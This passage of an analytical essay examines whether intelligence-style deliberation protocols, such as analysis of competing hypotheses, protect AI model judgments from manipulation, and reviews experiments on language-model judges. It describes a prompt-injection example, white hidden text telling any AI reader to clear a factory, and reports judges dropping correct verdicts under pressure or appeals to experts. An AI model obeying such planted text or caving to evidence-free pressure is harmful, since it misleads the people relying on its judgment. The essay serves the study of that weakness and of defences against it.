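# Structured deliberation at inference time as a defence against manipulation of AI judgments

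## What manipulation, judgment and a deliberation protocol mean here

A deliberation protocol is a fixed sequence of reasoning steps that a person or machine must complete before giving a judgment. Intelligence agencies teach their analysts such sequences, called structured analytic techniques. An analyst might list rival explanations and test each one, imagine that a forecast has turned out wrong and explain why, or ask a colleague to attack the conclusion. AI language models can follow the same steps when they answer a question. It is an open question whether this makes their judgments more accurate, and a separate one whether it makes those judgments harder for an interested party to manipulate.

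Suppose a town council wants to know why several thousand fish died in its river last August. It gives a language model twenty documents and asks how probable it is that discharge from a paint factory killed them. The other possible causes are fertiliser from farms upstream and a hot spell that reduced the oxygen in the water. Sixteen of the documents come from the council's files, and the other four come from the factory's owner, who wants a low estimate.

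The judgment here is the probability the model gives. Manipulation is input that someone chooses in order to move that judgment toward a preferred answer, whether or not the answer is true. The owner may well be right about the fish, but the four documents are still manipulation if the owner would have sent them even if they were wrong about it.

The owner could try to manipulate the model in at least five ways. The first is pressure without evidence, where the owner sends a follow-up message saying the model's first answer was plainly wrong and asking it to reconsider, but adds no new facts. The second is framing and order, which change only how the facts are presented. For example, the owner could put a summary at the front of the file, call the discharge "permitted outflow" in it, and ask whether anyone has proved the factory guilty. The third is selective true evidence, such as sending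 only the nine clean water samples out of forty, each of them accurate. The fourth is fabricated evidence, such as a fake laboratory report. The fifth is hiding instructions in the material, which security researchers call prompt injection. For example, the owner could add a line of white text on a white page that orders any AI system reading the file to clear the factory.

Procedures for weighing evidence address pressure, framing, selection and fabrication more directly than they address hidden instructions. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), the standard account of the best-known technique, has the analyst ask what they should expect to see if a given explanation were true, and why any of it is missing. That question draws attention to the thirty-one missing water samples. The chapter also suggests noting how easily someone could have faked each item. An angry message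 from the owner is about as likely if the factory killed the fish as if it did not, so a judge who asks how well the message fits each explanation will give it almost no weight.

A hidden instruction, by contrast, acts on the model doing the weighing. A model that obeys it can complete every step of a procedure and still enter whatever ratings the instruction specifies. The natural remedies are instead to remove hidden text before the model reads it or to build systems that treat documents as data and never as commands.

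### Measuring evidence and scoring judgments

The usual measure of how much a piece of evidence should count is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave British intelligence analysts an invented case in which a detainee belongs to one of four tribes, two hostile and two friendly. The population figures alone put the chance of a hostile tribe at 35 per cent. The detainee speaks Zimban, as do 75 per cent of people in each hostile tribe and 25 per cent in each friendly tribe, so the likelihood ratio is 0.75 divided by 0.25, which is 3. Multiplying the starting odds of 35 to 65 by 3 gives 105 to 65, or a probability of about 62 per cent that the detainee's tribe is hostile.

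The case file also records that the detainee has no political affiliation. That is true of 25 per cent of people in each hostile tribe and 75 per cent in each friendly one, a likelihood ratio of one third. If language and political affiliation are independent within each tribe, the two pieces of evidence cancel exactly and the probability returns to 35 per cent. So an informant who reported the language but left out the lack of political affiliation would have said only true things, yet would have moved a judge who made no arithmetic errors from 35 to 62 per cent. Better arithmetic on the reported facts cannot correct this, so the judge has to consider what the informant left out.

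Intelligence analysts use "diagnosticity" to mean how strongly a piece of evidence separates one hypothesis from another. Heuer gives the example of a fever, which is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence about which illness it is. An analyst can therefore have plenty of evidence that fits their favoured explanation but fits the others just as well.

Researchers often score the final judgment with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. If the detainee turns out to be friendly, the judge who said 62 per cent hostile scores 0.62 squared, about 0.38, while a judge who had stayed at 35 per cent scores about 0.12. But if the detainee turns out to be hostile, the manipulated judge does better, with about 0.14 against 0.42, because the manipulator happened to be pushing toward the truth. Researchers therefore cannot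 tell from a single case whether a judge withstood manipulation. An experiment needs many cases, including some in which the manipulator pushes toward the wrong answer and some in which the judge would be right to change its mind.

A harmful flip is a change from a correct judgment to a wrong one, and a beneficial revision is a change from a wrong judgment to a correct one. A model that never changed its answer would have no harmful flips, but it would also ignore an honest laboratory report that reached the council a day late. Because counting only harmful flips would make such a model look ideal, an evaluation needs to measure stubbornness as well as resistance to manipulation, and to measure both separately from accuracy on untampered evidence.

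### Protocols at inference time

Developers train a language model by adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves by some measure. Inference time is when somebody uses the finished model, with those numbers fixed. A protocol that operates at inference time leaves the model as it is and changes the questions it has to work through, so the council could apply one even to a model that it rents from a company and cannot retrain.

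The council might write the steps into its question, but the model could then skip or merge steps, or write a conclusion first and fill in the steps to match. A scaffold, meaning the prompts and code around a model that make it follow a sequence, can be stricter. The code might give the model one document and one explanation at a time, prompt it for a rating, store the rating, and calculate the final sum without the model. This may also limit the damage from a hidden instruction, since the instruction reaches the model only on calls that include the owner's document, but it doesn't protect the ratings on those calls.

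Models also deliberate without a scaffold. A model produces text in small pieces, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so the intermediate steps it writes can affect its answer. People call these written steps a chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, and it often raises alternatives and checks itself without prompting. This makes it harder to show that a protocol's steps help. If a scaffold makes a model write ten times as much and the answers improve, the improvement may come entirely from the extra computation. The fair comparison is an equal-compute baseline, in which the same model gets as much computation to use in some other way.

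### Where the analysts' techniques came from

The best known of the techniques grew out of a dispute over selective evidence. Richards Heuer moved to the CIA's analytic side in 1975 after 24 years in its operations branch, partly because of his involvement in the dispute over Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who had defected to the United States. Nosenko claimed inside knowledge about whether the Soviets had a mole in the CIA and about their denial of any role in President Kennedy's assassination. CIA officers disagreed bitterly over whether the KGB had sent him to deceive them.

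According to *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, an obituary in the CIA's journal, Heuer read the files and was persuaded by a thousand-page case against Nosenko, written by Nosenko's case officer, Tennent Bagley. Then a rebuttal by Bruce Solie of the Office of Security persuaded him of the opposite. Heuer decided that both men had argued like lawyers, picking the evidence that suited a conclusion they already held. In response, he developed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which an analyst scores every item of evidence against every hypothesis and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

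ACH was thus a tool against deception before it was a general aid to thinking. Heuer (2007), in *The Future of "Alternative Analysis"*, wrote that it was invented more than twenty years earlier for "the analysis of deception". He taught on a CIA deception course that began in the mid-1980s. James Bruce, who ran the course with him and wrote the recollections in the obituary, credits an early graduate with using ACH to expose a Libyan ruse that had convinced American analysts that an accidental fire had destroyed Libya's chemical weapons plant at Rabta. This is one success reported by a colleague, and nobody kept a count of the times the method misled an analyst.

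For years analysts could choose whether to use such methods, until two failures changed that. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of its final report, listed imagination first among four kinds of failure and called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination". The intelligence agencies already had methods for anticipating surprise attacks, but the commission found little sign that anyone had regularly applied them to al Qaeda, outside the study of chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It added that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had never examined, from the enemy's perspective, how an aircraft might be used as a weapon.

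The other failure was the judgment, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. According to PBS's *Intelligence failures background report*, a Senate committee blamed "group think", in which analysts presumed that the weapons existed and read the evidence accordingly. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, found that analysts had trouble stating their assumptions and explaining their logic. A procedure that makes people write down assumptions and alternatives seems like an obvious way to fix both problems.

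Scholars commonly date the obligation to use the techniques to the U.S. Congress's *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*. The Act requires the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" of their conclusions "as appropriate". The only method it names in that passage is red-team analysis, in which people take on the job of attacking a conclusion. Mandel and colleagues write that the Act mandated the techniques. That is stronger than the Act's wording, but it is a fair account of how the agencies understood the law, because "alternative analysis" was the current label for the whole family of techniques, including ACH, as Heuer used it in 2007. The techniques became a staple of analytic training, and Britain and other Western countries made similar reforms.

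Evidence that the techniques worked played a small part in their adoption. Mandel and colleagues say that agencies adopted most of them for their "perceived face validity", meaning that they looked like the right sort of remedy. Heuer's own case for ACH in 2007 also relies on face validity. India's nuclear test in 1998 took American intelligence by surprise, and he argued that ACH would have prevented this because an analyst using it would certainly have listed the hypothesis that India was concealing its preparations. He may be right, but he chose that hypothesis already knowing it was true.

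Some years later, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, reported that interviews in 2014 found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. The few experiments it could cite had mixed results. These admissions are more significant because James Bruce had taught with Heuer.

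### Two questions of transfer

Anyone who wants to use these techniques with a language model has to ask whether they worked for people and whether the model makes errors for the reasons the techniques were meant to address. The answer can be yes to one question and no to the other.

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of the techniques, presents them as a way to address several problems, including "the inherent limitations of the human mind". *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes three such limitations: most people cannot keep even three to five hypotheses in mind while checking how each new piece of information fits each one, they tend to stop at the first answer that seems good enough, and they look for support for what they already believe.

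Limited working memory is a poor description of a model that has all twenty documents and the half-finished table in its context, and a model does not get bored. Comparing twenty documents with seven explanations takes 140 ratings, and nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too time-consuming. If a technique disappointed because tired people with deadlines filled in the table carelessly, it might work better when a model uses it. But using a model would not fix a fault in the procedure itself. Mandel and colleagues object that ACH discards the evidence in favour of a hypothesis when it adds up the score, and a model that follows the rule will discard the same information.

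A step that helps human analysts could do little for AI models. Heuer's chapter tells analysts to draw up their hypotheses in a group of people with different backgrounds, since people are bad at thinking of all the possibilities alone. Ten copies of one model share the same training and may well overlook the same explanation. Writing the reasoning down may help a hurried analyst a good deal but add almost nothing for a reasoning model that already does so.

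Some of a model's weaknesses also have no close human counterpart. If a defector's papers contained a line ordering the reader to believe him, an analyst would treat it as a clue about the defector, but a model may simply comply. Nobody at the CIA in the 1980s had reason to design a technique to prevent that.

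## How easily language models' judgments can be moved

Suppose a model has answered a hundred yes-or-no questions and then receives a message that makes it think again. Some of its right answers will turn wrong, and some of its wrong answers will turn right. Whether the message did any good depends on three numbers. One is the share of answers that were right at first (a). The others are the harmful flip rate among those right answers (h) and the beneficial revision rate among the wrong ones (f). Accuracy afterwards is

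a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f

The first part counts the right answers the model kept, and the second counts the wrong answers it corrected. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) uses the same split to study models that review their own work, and calls 1 − h the "confidence level" and f the "critique score".

If a model starts with 80 right answers out of 100, then spoils 10 per cent of the right answers and corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones, it loses 8, gains 6 and ends with 78. It corrected wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoiled right ones, but its accuracy still fell because it had four times as many right answers to spoil. To break even, it would have had to correct 8 of its 20 wrong answers, a rate of 0.4. In general, accuracy improves only if f, the share of wrong answers corrected, exceeds h × a/(1 − a), where h is the share of right answers spoiled (the harmful flip rate)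 and a is the starting accuracy. This threshold rises with a, so the better a judge already is, the harder it is for a second look to help. A model that starts at 95 per cent accuracy and has a harmful flip rate of only 5 per cent would have to correct 95 per cent of its mistakes to break even.

If a second look lowers accuracy, further rounds of revision don't recover the loss. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that the two rates stay constant from one round to the next, in which case accuracy approaches f/(h + f) regardless of where it started. In the example that limit is 75 per cent, so accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 78, then to 76.8, and keeps falling toward 75.

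The identity also shows why a low flip rate is weak evidence of good judgment. The four imaginary judges below all start with 80 right answers out of 100.

| Judge | Harmful flip rate | Beneficial revision rate | Answers changed | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never revises | 0% | 0% | 0 | 80 |
| Rarely revises | 5% | 5% | 5 | 77 |
| The example above | 10% | 30% | 14 | 78 |
| Revises with discrimination | 5% | 60% | 16 | 88 |

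Ranking these judges only by how few answers they changed would put the best one last. The judge that rarely revises looks steady, but it also keeps its answer after nearly all the messages that should have corrected it. Most of the experiments below measure harmful changes and leave out beneficial ones, so they can show that a model resisted something but not that it did so for a good reason.

### Arguing with a judge after its verdict

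Developers often use one language model to decide which of two other models gave the better answer. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tested what happens when somebody argues with such a judge after it has decided. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose between two candidate answers to each of 100 prompts from two standard benchmarks. Both models date from 2024, and neither is a reasoning model.

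When the researchers asked the judge the same question again, 2 of 200 verdicts changed. When they neutrally invited it to reconsider, none changed. They then challenged each verdict in favour of the answer the judge had rejected. In some challenges they only expressed doubt, in others they said that outside experts disagreed, and in the rest they argued for the rejected answer. Across all three kinds of challenge, 49 per cent of verdicts flipped. The appeal to experts flipped 74 per cent.

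On the 86 pairs with human preferences, the judges at first agreed with the human choice 68 per cent of the time. They then abandoned verdicts that agreed with people almost as often as those that did not (45 against 54 per cent). By the identity, these rates lower agreement to about 55 per cent, and f would have had to be 0.96, rather than 0.54, to prevent a loss. The challenges carried no information about which verdicts were wrong, because they opposed whatever the judge had said. Giving some weight to a report that experts disagree is sensible in general, since it can be real evidence.

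In the experiment just described, every challenge favoured the answer the judge had rejected, so the results can't show whether judges drop a verdict whenever anyone objects or adopt whichever answer the challenger favours. Dutta and Moharir therefore ran a second version in which they chose the favoured answer without regard to the verdict, so that about half of the challenges supported what the judge had already said. This time 19.4 per cent of verdicts flipped, and 31.7 per cent did under the appeal to experts. Yet the judges chose the favoured answer 49.4 per cent of the time after a challenge, against 51.3 per cent after neutral reconsideration. The challenges led judges to change their verdicts but did not, on average, move them toward the favoured answer.

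Those figures imply that about 9 of every 100 verdicts moved toward the named answer and about 11 moved away from it, which is slightly odd because it means some judges dropped a verdict just after hearing it defended. The figures also fit poorly with the first experiment. If opposing challenges had again overturned 49 per cent of verdicts, those alone would have flipped about 24 per cent of the total, more than the 19.4 per cent observed. The two versions must have differed in something besides the choice of target, so it seems safer to treat 49 per cent as the result of a deliberately severe test than as a typical rate.

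Even without steering, objections can bias a judge's verdicts, because real challengers choose when to object. The factory's owner will not dispute a low estimate. If he objects only to verdicts that go against him, a judge that wavers under objection will end up favouring him. Even in the milder experiment, roughly 18 per cent of opposing challenges succeeded.

The judge's stated confidence did not show which verdicts would flip. It was between 70 and 100 out of 100 for every verdict, including those that flipped. Disagreement between the judges was a better signal. In the severe version, pairs on which the two models had initially disagreed flipped 75 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for the others. When the researchers applied the challenges in sequence, 10.2 per cent of verdicts differed from the original after the expression of doubt, 39.0 per cent after the appeal to experts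 and 18.6 per cent after the argument. Some verdicts therefore returned to the original after the argument, which does not fit easily with any theory that assumes constant flip rates.

Dutta and Moharir also found that the justifications given after a judge reversed its verdict shared little wording with the earlier ones, which they take as a sign of rationalisation. This is weak evidence, since a judge that had genuinely revised its assessment would also give new reasons. They propose requiring the judge to identify a specific error in its evaluation before it can change a verdict. This would be a small deliberation protocol, but they did not test it.

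### When only the procedure changes

A model's verdict can change without anyone arguing with it. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or answer that there was too little information. Another model then rewrote each story in eleven ways meant to preserve the underlying conflict.

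The rewriting flipped 12.4 per cent of verdicts on average. Some of that is noise, because the models gave a different verdict between 4 and 13 per cent of the time when they judged the same story again. Trivial edits, such as an added remark about the weather, flipped 7.5 per cent, which is within the noise. Short persuasive additions flipped 10.8 per cent, though not always in the intended direction. A sentence in which the narrator denied doing anything wrong increased the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 1.9 percentage points. Retelling the story from a different point of view, or in a style that no longer sounded like the forum, flipped 24.3 per cent.

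Changing the procedure instead of the story changed verdicts about as often. On a sample of 100 unaltered stories, asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it flipped 22.8 per cent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation, flipped 22.5 per cent. The verdicts from those two arrangements differed from each other 28.0 per cent of the time. When the researchers dropped the instructions and the fixed verdict categories, the figure rose to 55 per cent, although another model then had to infer each verdict from free-form advice.

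This result complicates testing a deliberation protocol, because a protocol is itself a change of procedure. Asking for reasons before the verdict is about the simplest such change, and it changed more than a fifth of the verdicts. A more elaborate protocol will probably change many verdicts too, whether or not it has any merit, so changed verdicts are little evidence that a protocol works until someone shows that the changes were improvements. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva could not show this because family quarrels on Reddit have no established correct verdicts, so neither h nor f can be calculated from their data.

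Their results also suggest that whoever writes the procedure can influence the outcome. When the models had to state a verdict first, they blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 per cent of cases. With no instructions to judge, they did so in 9.2 per cent and mostly gave sympathetic practical advice.

The researchers then repeated the exercise with four reasoning models: o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. These flipped 19.4 per cent of verdicts when the procedure changed, from 17.2 per cent for o3-mini to 22.9 per cent for QwQ-32B. That is slightly below the roughly 22 to 28 per cent for the main models and well above the 12.4 per cent for changes of content. The small gap between the two groups should not be credited to reasoning, because they contain different models and the figures come from different samples of stories. Claude with extended thinking flipped 18.3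 per cent, more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet without it, which flipped 13 per cent when the explanation came first and 11 per cent when the instructions moved.

Some of the models' written reasoning included explicit checking, in which the model went back over its conclusion or considered another reading of the dispute. Where the models did this under all three procedures, their verdicts agreed across procedures 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent where they never did it. This is probably because hard stories lead to both checking and inconsistent verdicts, rather than because checking makes a model waver. When one model checked itself on a story, the others did too 85.2 per cent of the time.

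### Whether ordinary reasoning already protects

In *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's built-in reasoning isn't enough to resist manipulation. If reasoning at length were enough, a protocol such as the matrix one they propose would add little. Part of their case rests on three earlier findings, about false premises, majorities and persuasion. The findings are real, but the original experiments are narrower than the citations suggest.

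#### False premises

Liu and colleagues write that injected false premises reduce accuracy by 10 to 72 per cent even when a model has the right knowledge. The figure comes from *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* by Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), who had eight models reason step by step through 400 mathematics questions that came with wrong equations like those a confused student might write. They scored each model only on questions it had already solved without the equations, so the fall in accuracy is close to the harmful flip rate.

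The fall of 10 to 72 per cent is relative, and it describes models that the researchers had told to correct any errors in the question. GPT-4o-mini fell from 98.0 per cent to 88.2, and Mixtral 8×7B from 76.9 to 21.4. Without the instruction, the range was 12.6 to 65.7 per cent. The instruction improved the results of only five of the eight models. The smallest, a Llama model with one billion parameters, did much worse with it because its attempted corrections produced new wrong equations.

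Step-by-step reasoning therefore gave these models poor protection against a premise they could have disproved with school algebra. A fabricated laboratory report would be harder to detect, since nothing on the page contradicts it. But all eight were ordinary instruction-following models from 2024, several of them small, and the best of them lost the least. The range is weak evidence of how a current reasoning model would do.

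In the same paper, when the researchers forced the model's first step to be an accurate correction of the false equations, the three-billion-parameter Llama model recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. Corrections inserted later in the reasoning helped less, which favours protocols that check the premises before reasoning from them. However, the instruction to correct errors lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions without false equations from 98.0 to 96.1 per cent. An experiment with only misleading inputs would not have detected this small loss.

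#### Majorities

Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* that reasoning models conform less. They simulated an online forum in which several copies of a model, each with an assigned personality and opinion, debated a controversial question over five rounds. Copies of the reasoning model o1-mini shifted toward the majority in 3.13 per cent of their opportunities to do so, and copies of GPT-4o in 19.45 per cent, the highest rate of all the models tested.

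None of these questions had a right answer, so the experiment cannot distinguish resistance from stubbornness. The instructions also gave each participant a position to hold, and a model that follows instructions more faithfully will hold its position longer, regardless of how strong it judges the arguments to be. The low figure for o1-mini may partly reflect how closely it follows instructions.

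*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) is better evidence, because it used tasks with right answers and compared the same models on the same items. Twelve models faced a unanimous majority, as in Solomon Asch's experiments, where people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. The models conformed 13.3 per cent of the time when they answered directly and 6.7 per cent when instructed to reason step by step. The paper gives 32 per cent as the human rate. Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, which is partly sensible, because a judge that doesn't know the answer has good reason to listen to others who might.

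Reasoning roughly halved conformity here, but the rate of conformity before any reasoning varies widely. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama3-70B conformed 69.9 per cent of the time in one set-up when six other participants agreed with each other, and 32.6 per cent when only three did. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that the share of participants that gave in to a majority was 8 per cent for the small Qwen3.5-4B, 39 per cent for the larger Qwen3.6-27B and 90 per cent for a Llama model. Larger models are evidently not always more resistant. Anyone who tests a protocol on a single model could find a large benefit or none, depending on the model.

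#### Persuasion

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had models try to talk each other out of correct answers on a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They told the persuader to assume that a particular wrong option was true and argue for it, then asked the other model to answer after reading the argument. Three of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, have a long-reasoning mode that can be turned on or off, which allows an unusually clean comparison. With reasoning on, they adopted the wrong answer less often, by 3.4 percentage points on average, and by 10.4 points when the persuader also attached its own reasoning to the argument. For models without such a mode, simply telling them to think step by step helped a little, but less.

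Liu and colleagues write that this protection appears "precisely when the initial answer was already correct", and that it therefore entrenches the error when the answer was wrong. The experiment doesn't support either claim, because Zhao and colleagues tested factual persuasion only on questions the model had answered correctly. They measured h but not f. Entrenchment is a reasonable worry, and there is a hint of it in their separate tests on matters of opinion, where Hunyuan-7B moved an average of 53 per cent of the way toward the persuader's position with reasoning on and 87 per cent with it off. Reasoning may have made the model harder to persuade in general, or it may have made the model weigh the arguments more carefully. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test that starts with wrong answers and uses an honest persuader.

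The same paper shows that a model can be moved with little argument. With Hunyuan-7B as the persuader and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without a reasoning mode, as the target, the argument alone succeeded 46.3 per cent of the time. Attaching the persuader's reasoning raised this to 65.8 per cent, but meaningless padding of the same length raised it to 62.3 per cent, and repeating the bare conclusion raised it to 70.9 per cent. Padding can be added as easily to an argument for a false answer as to one for a true answer, so its likelihood ratio is one and it should not affect the target's judgment. Content did matter in one respect, since the success rate fell to 32.4 per cent, below that of the argument alone, when the researchers substituted another model's reasoning about the same question.

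Zhao and colleagues also tried a short prompt that told the target to look for unsupported or purely rhetorical claims. The prompt reduced persuasion in several models. They acknowledge that it can also suppress useful changes of mind, and that a persuader who adapts may get around it.

#### More computation, and more recent models

The most encouraging evidence for built-in reasoning comes from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let o1-preview and o1-mini spend more computation on reasoning when given inputs designed to make them fail, without training the models against these attacks. More reasoning improved robustness across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate fell toward zero, though there were important exceptions. This suggests that letting a model think for longer provides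 some of the benefit people hope to get from a protocol, and comparing the protocol with an equal-compute baseline would reveal this. The result doesn't settle the question for judgments, because a judge should ignore attacks but sometimes be persuaded by what it reads. If it treated every submission as an attack, it would reject honest evidence too.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models, but noted that the earlier work assumed the attacker could not see the reasoning. When they removed that assumption, more computation consistently made the models less robust. Companies can hide a model's reasoning from outsiders, but a town council may find that harder, because people affected by its decisions could reasonably demand to see how the model reached them. Hiding the reasoning would also remove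 one attraction of a structured protocol, that it leaves a record for people to inspect.

Nearly all of these experiments used models that are now a year or more out of date. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), published in November, used newer models, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as the persuaders and mostly smaller models as the targets. Its estimated effects vary too much for an average to be very informative. Gemini 3.1 had an effect of +0.67 on Gemma 4-31B in one setting, +0.48 in another and −0.30 in a third. In that third setting, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 had no measurable effect on either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Mini, but GPT-5.4 had an effect of +0.38 on GPT-5.4 Mini. Newer models have not become uniformly hard to persuade, and a target that resists one persuader may be swayed by another. A test of a protocol therefore needs its own baseline, measured with the same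 target, persuader and setting and with the model's ordinary reasoning switched on.

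## Analysis of competing hypotheses and its tests on people

Intelligence analysts were using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) decades before anyone tried it with a language model. Researchers have tested it on several hundred people, and on the whole it hasn't helped, partly because of how participants carried out the steps and partly because of the steps themselves.

### The eight steps

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer divides the method into eight steps. The town council with the dead fish would start by listing every possible cause, including unlikely ones. It could then drop a cause that the evidence contradicts, but not one that merely lacks support so far. Heuer's example is deception, which analysts drop too early because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence of it. He warns that more than seven hypotheses may be unmanageable.

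In the second step, the council lists its evidence. Heuer's use of "evidence" includes assumptions, so the council also lists its own, such as a belief that the factory would never risk a fine. Such assumptions often determine the conclusion without appearing anywhere in the file.

The third step is the matrix, with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. The council takes one item of evidence at a time and asks how well it fits each hypothesis before moving to the next. A low oxygen reading, for instance, fits both the hot spell and the fertiliser, which feeds algae that eventually use up the oxygen, so it does little to separate them. Heuer thinks this step may be the most important, and it is also the furthest from how people normally work.

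Next the council refines the matrix. It rewords hypotheses, merges any it can't distinguish using the evidence, and deletes items of evidence that fit every hypothesis equally well, keeping a separate record of them. In the fifth step it works down the columns, trying to reject each hypothesis, and draws a tentative conclusion. It then checks how that conclusion would change if the few items that decided it were wrong or misleading. Heuer illustrates this with an invented matrix on whether Iraq would retaliate after American bombs hit its intelligence headquarters in 1993, in which a single assumption turns the result against one of the three hypotheses. In the last two steps the council reports how likely each hypothesis is and lists in advance the observations that would change its conclusion.

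### The arithmetic of the matrix

In Heuer's original, informal scoring, an analyst could fill the cells with pluses and minuses, and the hypothesis with the fewest minuses was probably the most likely. He called this a rough ranking and insisted that "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." Later versions use numbers, from −2 for "highly inconsistent" to 2 for "highly consistent", and add up only the negative ones. Some software also weights the ratings, so that "very inconsistent" counts 4 points against a hypothesis if the evidence is highly credible and relevant, and 1 point if it is neither.

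Mandel and colleagues illustrate this rule with five items of evidence and two hypotheses. Hypothesis A gets the ratings 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A's inconsistency score is −2 and B's is −1, so ACH ranks B above A, although four of the five items strongly support A and almost nothing supports B.

Bayes' theorem would combine the same judgments differently. It starts with each hypothesis's prior probability, which is its probability before the evidence came in. If the items of evidence are independent, it multiplies that prior by the probability of each item if the hypothesis were true, and compares the products. ACH ratings don't correspond to fixed probabilities, but for illustration the five ratings from 2 down to −2 can stand for probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

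| Item | Rating under A | Rating under B | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Result** | **−2** | **−1** | **0.066** | **0.026** |

If A and B were equally probable beforehand, A is now about 2.5 times as probable as B, or 71 per cent against 29 if there are no other hypotheses.

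Heuer's advice to look for evidence against a hypothesis is sound by Bayes' theorem, which also penalises hypotheses, since multiplying by a probability can never make a product larger. But Bayes' theorem penalises B for items 1, 2 and 4, which had only an even chance of turning up if B were true, and ACH does not. ACH scores a hypothesis that strongly predicted the evidence no better than one that gave the evidence an even chance. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that observations can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan, for example, disproves "all swans are white". Few intelligence questions are about universal claims, and no single observation is likely to refute a hypothesis such as that Iran is developing a nuclear weapon.

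The matrix also omits prior probabilities. If B had started out three times as probable as A, B would end up slightly ahead, at about 55 per cent. ACH would again rank B first, this time correctly, but only by luck.

Dependence between items causes a similar problem. If items 1, 2 and 4 were copies of one report, a careful judge would count them once, and B would again come out slightly ahead, at 56 per cent. ACH ignores all supporting evidence, so the repetition doesn't affect its result here. But it does count repeated evidence against a hypothesis. If three newspapers had copied the damaging report about A, an analyst who listed each of them would count the report against A three times. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites another experiment in which ACH users made this kind of mistake, tending to rate two perfectly correlated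 clues as if they were independent.

The coarse scale adds some noise of its own. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count more strongly against B. All of them give A a total of −5. But they differ in how readily they use the −2 rating, and so they score B at −6, −5 and −3. The analyst with −6 therefore prefers A, the one with −5 has a tie, and the one with −3 prefers B. (Mandel and colleagues state the two preferences the other way round, which looks like a slip.)

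Heuer's chapter contains most of a remedy, an optional refinement in which analysts write in each cell how likely they would be to see that item of evidence if that hypothesis were true. Applying Bayes' theorem to those numbers then requires only the prior probabilities and some account of which items depend on each other. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that a British defence ministry handbook has analysts judge the same likelihood, but then convert it into a score from 0 to 4 and add up the scores. This version gives hypotheses credit for supporting evidence, which Heuer's rule does not allow, though both methods are called ACH.

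### Does it reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer wanted ACH to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The best-known test is in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* by Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008). An earlier technical report by the same team, with the same title (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004), appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

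Researchers gave 24 employees of a research corporation the case of the 1989 gun turret explosion on the American battleship USS Iowa. The possible explanations were that a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, that friction had caused a spark, and that the gun captain had planted a device. Half of the participants received a tutorial in ACH and filled in a matrix as they read. Everyone received 60 items of evidence in four batches, and after each batch divided 100 points among the three explanations. The researchers arranged the evidence so that the first two batches favoured ramming and sabotage. Most of the evidence against those explanations came later, and the researchers thought that the full set of evidence best supported friction.

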